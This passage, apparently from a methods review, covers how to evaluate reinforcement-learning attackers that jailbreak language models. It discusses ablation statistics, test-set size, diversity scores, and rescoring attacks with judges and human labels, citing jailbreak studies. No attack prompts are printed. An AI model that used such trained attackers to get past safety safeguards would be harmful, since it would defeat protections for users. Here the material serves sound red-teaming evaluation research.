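Success rates near 100% can also make components look redundant. Suppose two components each multiply the odds of success by nine, whether or not the other is present. An attacker with neither succeeds 50% of the time, with either one 90%, and with both 98.8%. Adding one component to the bare method raises the success rate by 40 points, but removing one from the full method lowers it by only about 9. A harder target would make each component's contribution easier to see.

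Small test sets also hide differences between attackers, because their results are noisy. Tava tested attackers on 26 behaviours, so each behaviour counts for nearly 4 points of ASR@1. At a success rate of 50%, the 95% interval for ASR@1 is about ±19 points, and the interval for the difference between two attackers is ±27 points if their results are independent. The test set was large enough for Tava's purpose, since success rose by 58 to 81 points over training. Detecting a 10-point difference between two finished attackers would take about 390 behaviours by the power rule given earlier, or fewer with a paired analysis.

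Tava also recorded eight attacks on each behaviour, 208 in all, but attacks on the same behaviour tend to succeed or fail together. If their results have a correlation of 0.3, the 208 attacks give about as much information as 67 independent ones, and the interval is ±12 points. Adding behaviours therefore narrows the interval more than adding attacks on the same ones.

### What a diversity score rewards

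Most diversity scores are distances between embeddings, so they depend on which texts the embedding model places close together. They also depend on length, as the adjusted results in Tava's studies showed. A second measure is a useful check only if it doesn't share these weaknesses. Tava's strategy labels partly share them, because Tava used the same embedding model to match each attack to the closest of seven short descriptions. Liu and colleagues had a language model sort attacks into tactics, which is a more independent check.

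A component can also raise a diversity score by making the attacks worse. Random strings of words differ greatly from each other, so an attacker that drifts into gibberish after losing its KL penalty may seem more varied. In *RedRFT*, Zheng and colleagues criticise earlier papers for including such prompts in their diversity results. *CoFiBreak* (2026) addresses the problem during training by giving its diversity reward only to attacks that are effective enough. An ablation can address it during scoring by counting only readable, successful attacks.

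Zheng and colleagues also object to papers that report the novelty reward from training as their measure of diversity. The reward compares each prompt with a growing collection of earlier ones, so the same prompt can get different scores at different times. For example, if prompts are spread evenly through a ten-dimensional space, having ten times as many shrinks the typical distance to the nearest neighbour by about 21%. The attacker would seem to lose variety even if it had not changed. The same problem would affect a comparison between two arms trained for different lengths of time.

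The replacement metric scores every prompt after training ends, against the same final collection, so the standard no longer shifts during training. A prompt's diversity score is −ln ρ, where ρ is the density of prompts around it, which means prompts in sparse regions score higher. But the collection contains everything the attacker wrote during training. An attacker that explored widely and then collapsed into writing similar prompts could still score well, so the metric describes the search better than it describes the finished attacker.

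The overall score multiplies each prompt's toxicity by its diversity, measured as −ln ρ, and adds up the products, leaving out gibberish and prompts below a toxicity threshold. The balance between toxicity and diversity is somewhat arbitrary, because measuring distances in different units adds a constant to every diversity score. Suppose one attacker has a total toxicity of 100 and a diversity score of 2 for every prompt, and another has 60 and 4. The second scores higher, 240 to 200. If a change of units adds 3 to every diversity score, the first scores higher, 500 to 420. Reporting toxicity and diversity separately avoids this problem.

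A diversity reward, like the penalty in Tan and colleagues' study, has an advantage if the diversity score uses the same embedding model as the reward. Scoring the saved prompts with a different embedding model would show whether the gain depends on the shared model.

### Checks on saved attacks

Rescoring saved attacks takes no new training and costs little. Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 replies with a new version of their judge for $0.14. At that price, rescoring eight attacks on each of 400 behaviours for 12 attackers would cost about $1.24. Judges that write out their reasoning cost more, but far less than training another attacker.

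Counting how often a judge uses each label is easy and can reveal a problem even when the judge's agreement rate looks acceptable. One of Bin Safi's judges marked none of 900 replies from a Gemma model as compliant, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78% of them because most were plain refusals.

Researchers can also rescore the attacks with several judges and check whether the components still rank in the same order. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports results this way because its judges agreed only moderately on individual replies. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recent judges gave ASR@1 scores that differed by about 30% on two of the targets. Chong's retrieval study, which is not about red teaming, found one interaction that stood out, but it shrank when other models rated the answers.

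Human labels take more effort but can correct errors that all the judges share. If people label samples of both flagged and unflagged replies from each arm, without knowing which arm a reply came from, the corrected success rate is

ASR · p + (1 − ASR) · m

where p is the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful and m is the share of unflagged replies that are. With an ASR of 40%, p at 85% and m at 5%, the corrected rate is 37%. Labelling 100 replies of each kind per arm adds an uncertainty of about ±5 points to the difference between two arms. That would expose a large artefact like the one in the KL example, but not an error of 2 points. An ablation with four arms would need 800 labels.

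A single check of the judge on replies pooled across arms is less useful. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three annotators on 96 of 100 replies. This is good evidence that a strong judge can do far better than chance, but 100 replies spread over many arms can't show whether the four errors were concentrated in one arm.

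All these checks require the team to have saved every prompt and reply, along with its arm, seed and behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their critique because the existing logs lacked the necessary detail. Rescoring also can't show what an attacker would have learned from a different judge, because that requires new training. *CoFiBreak* includes one such test, in which the attacker's success and diversity stayed about the same after the team replaced the judge in its reward with StrongREJECT.
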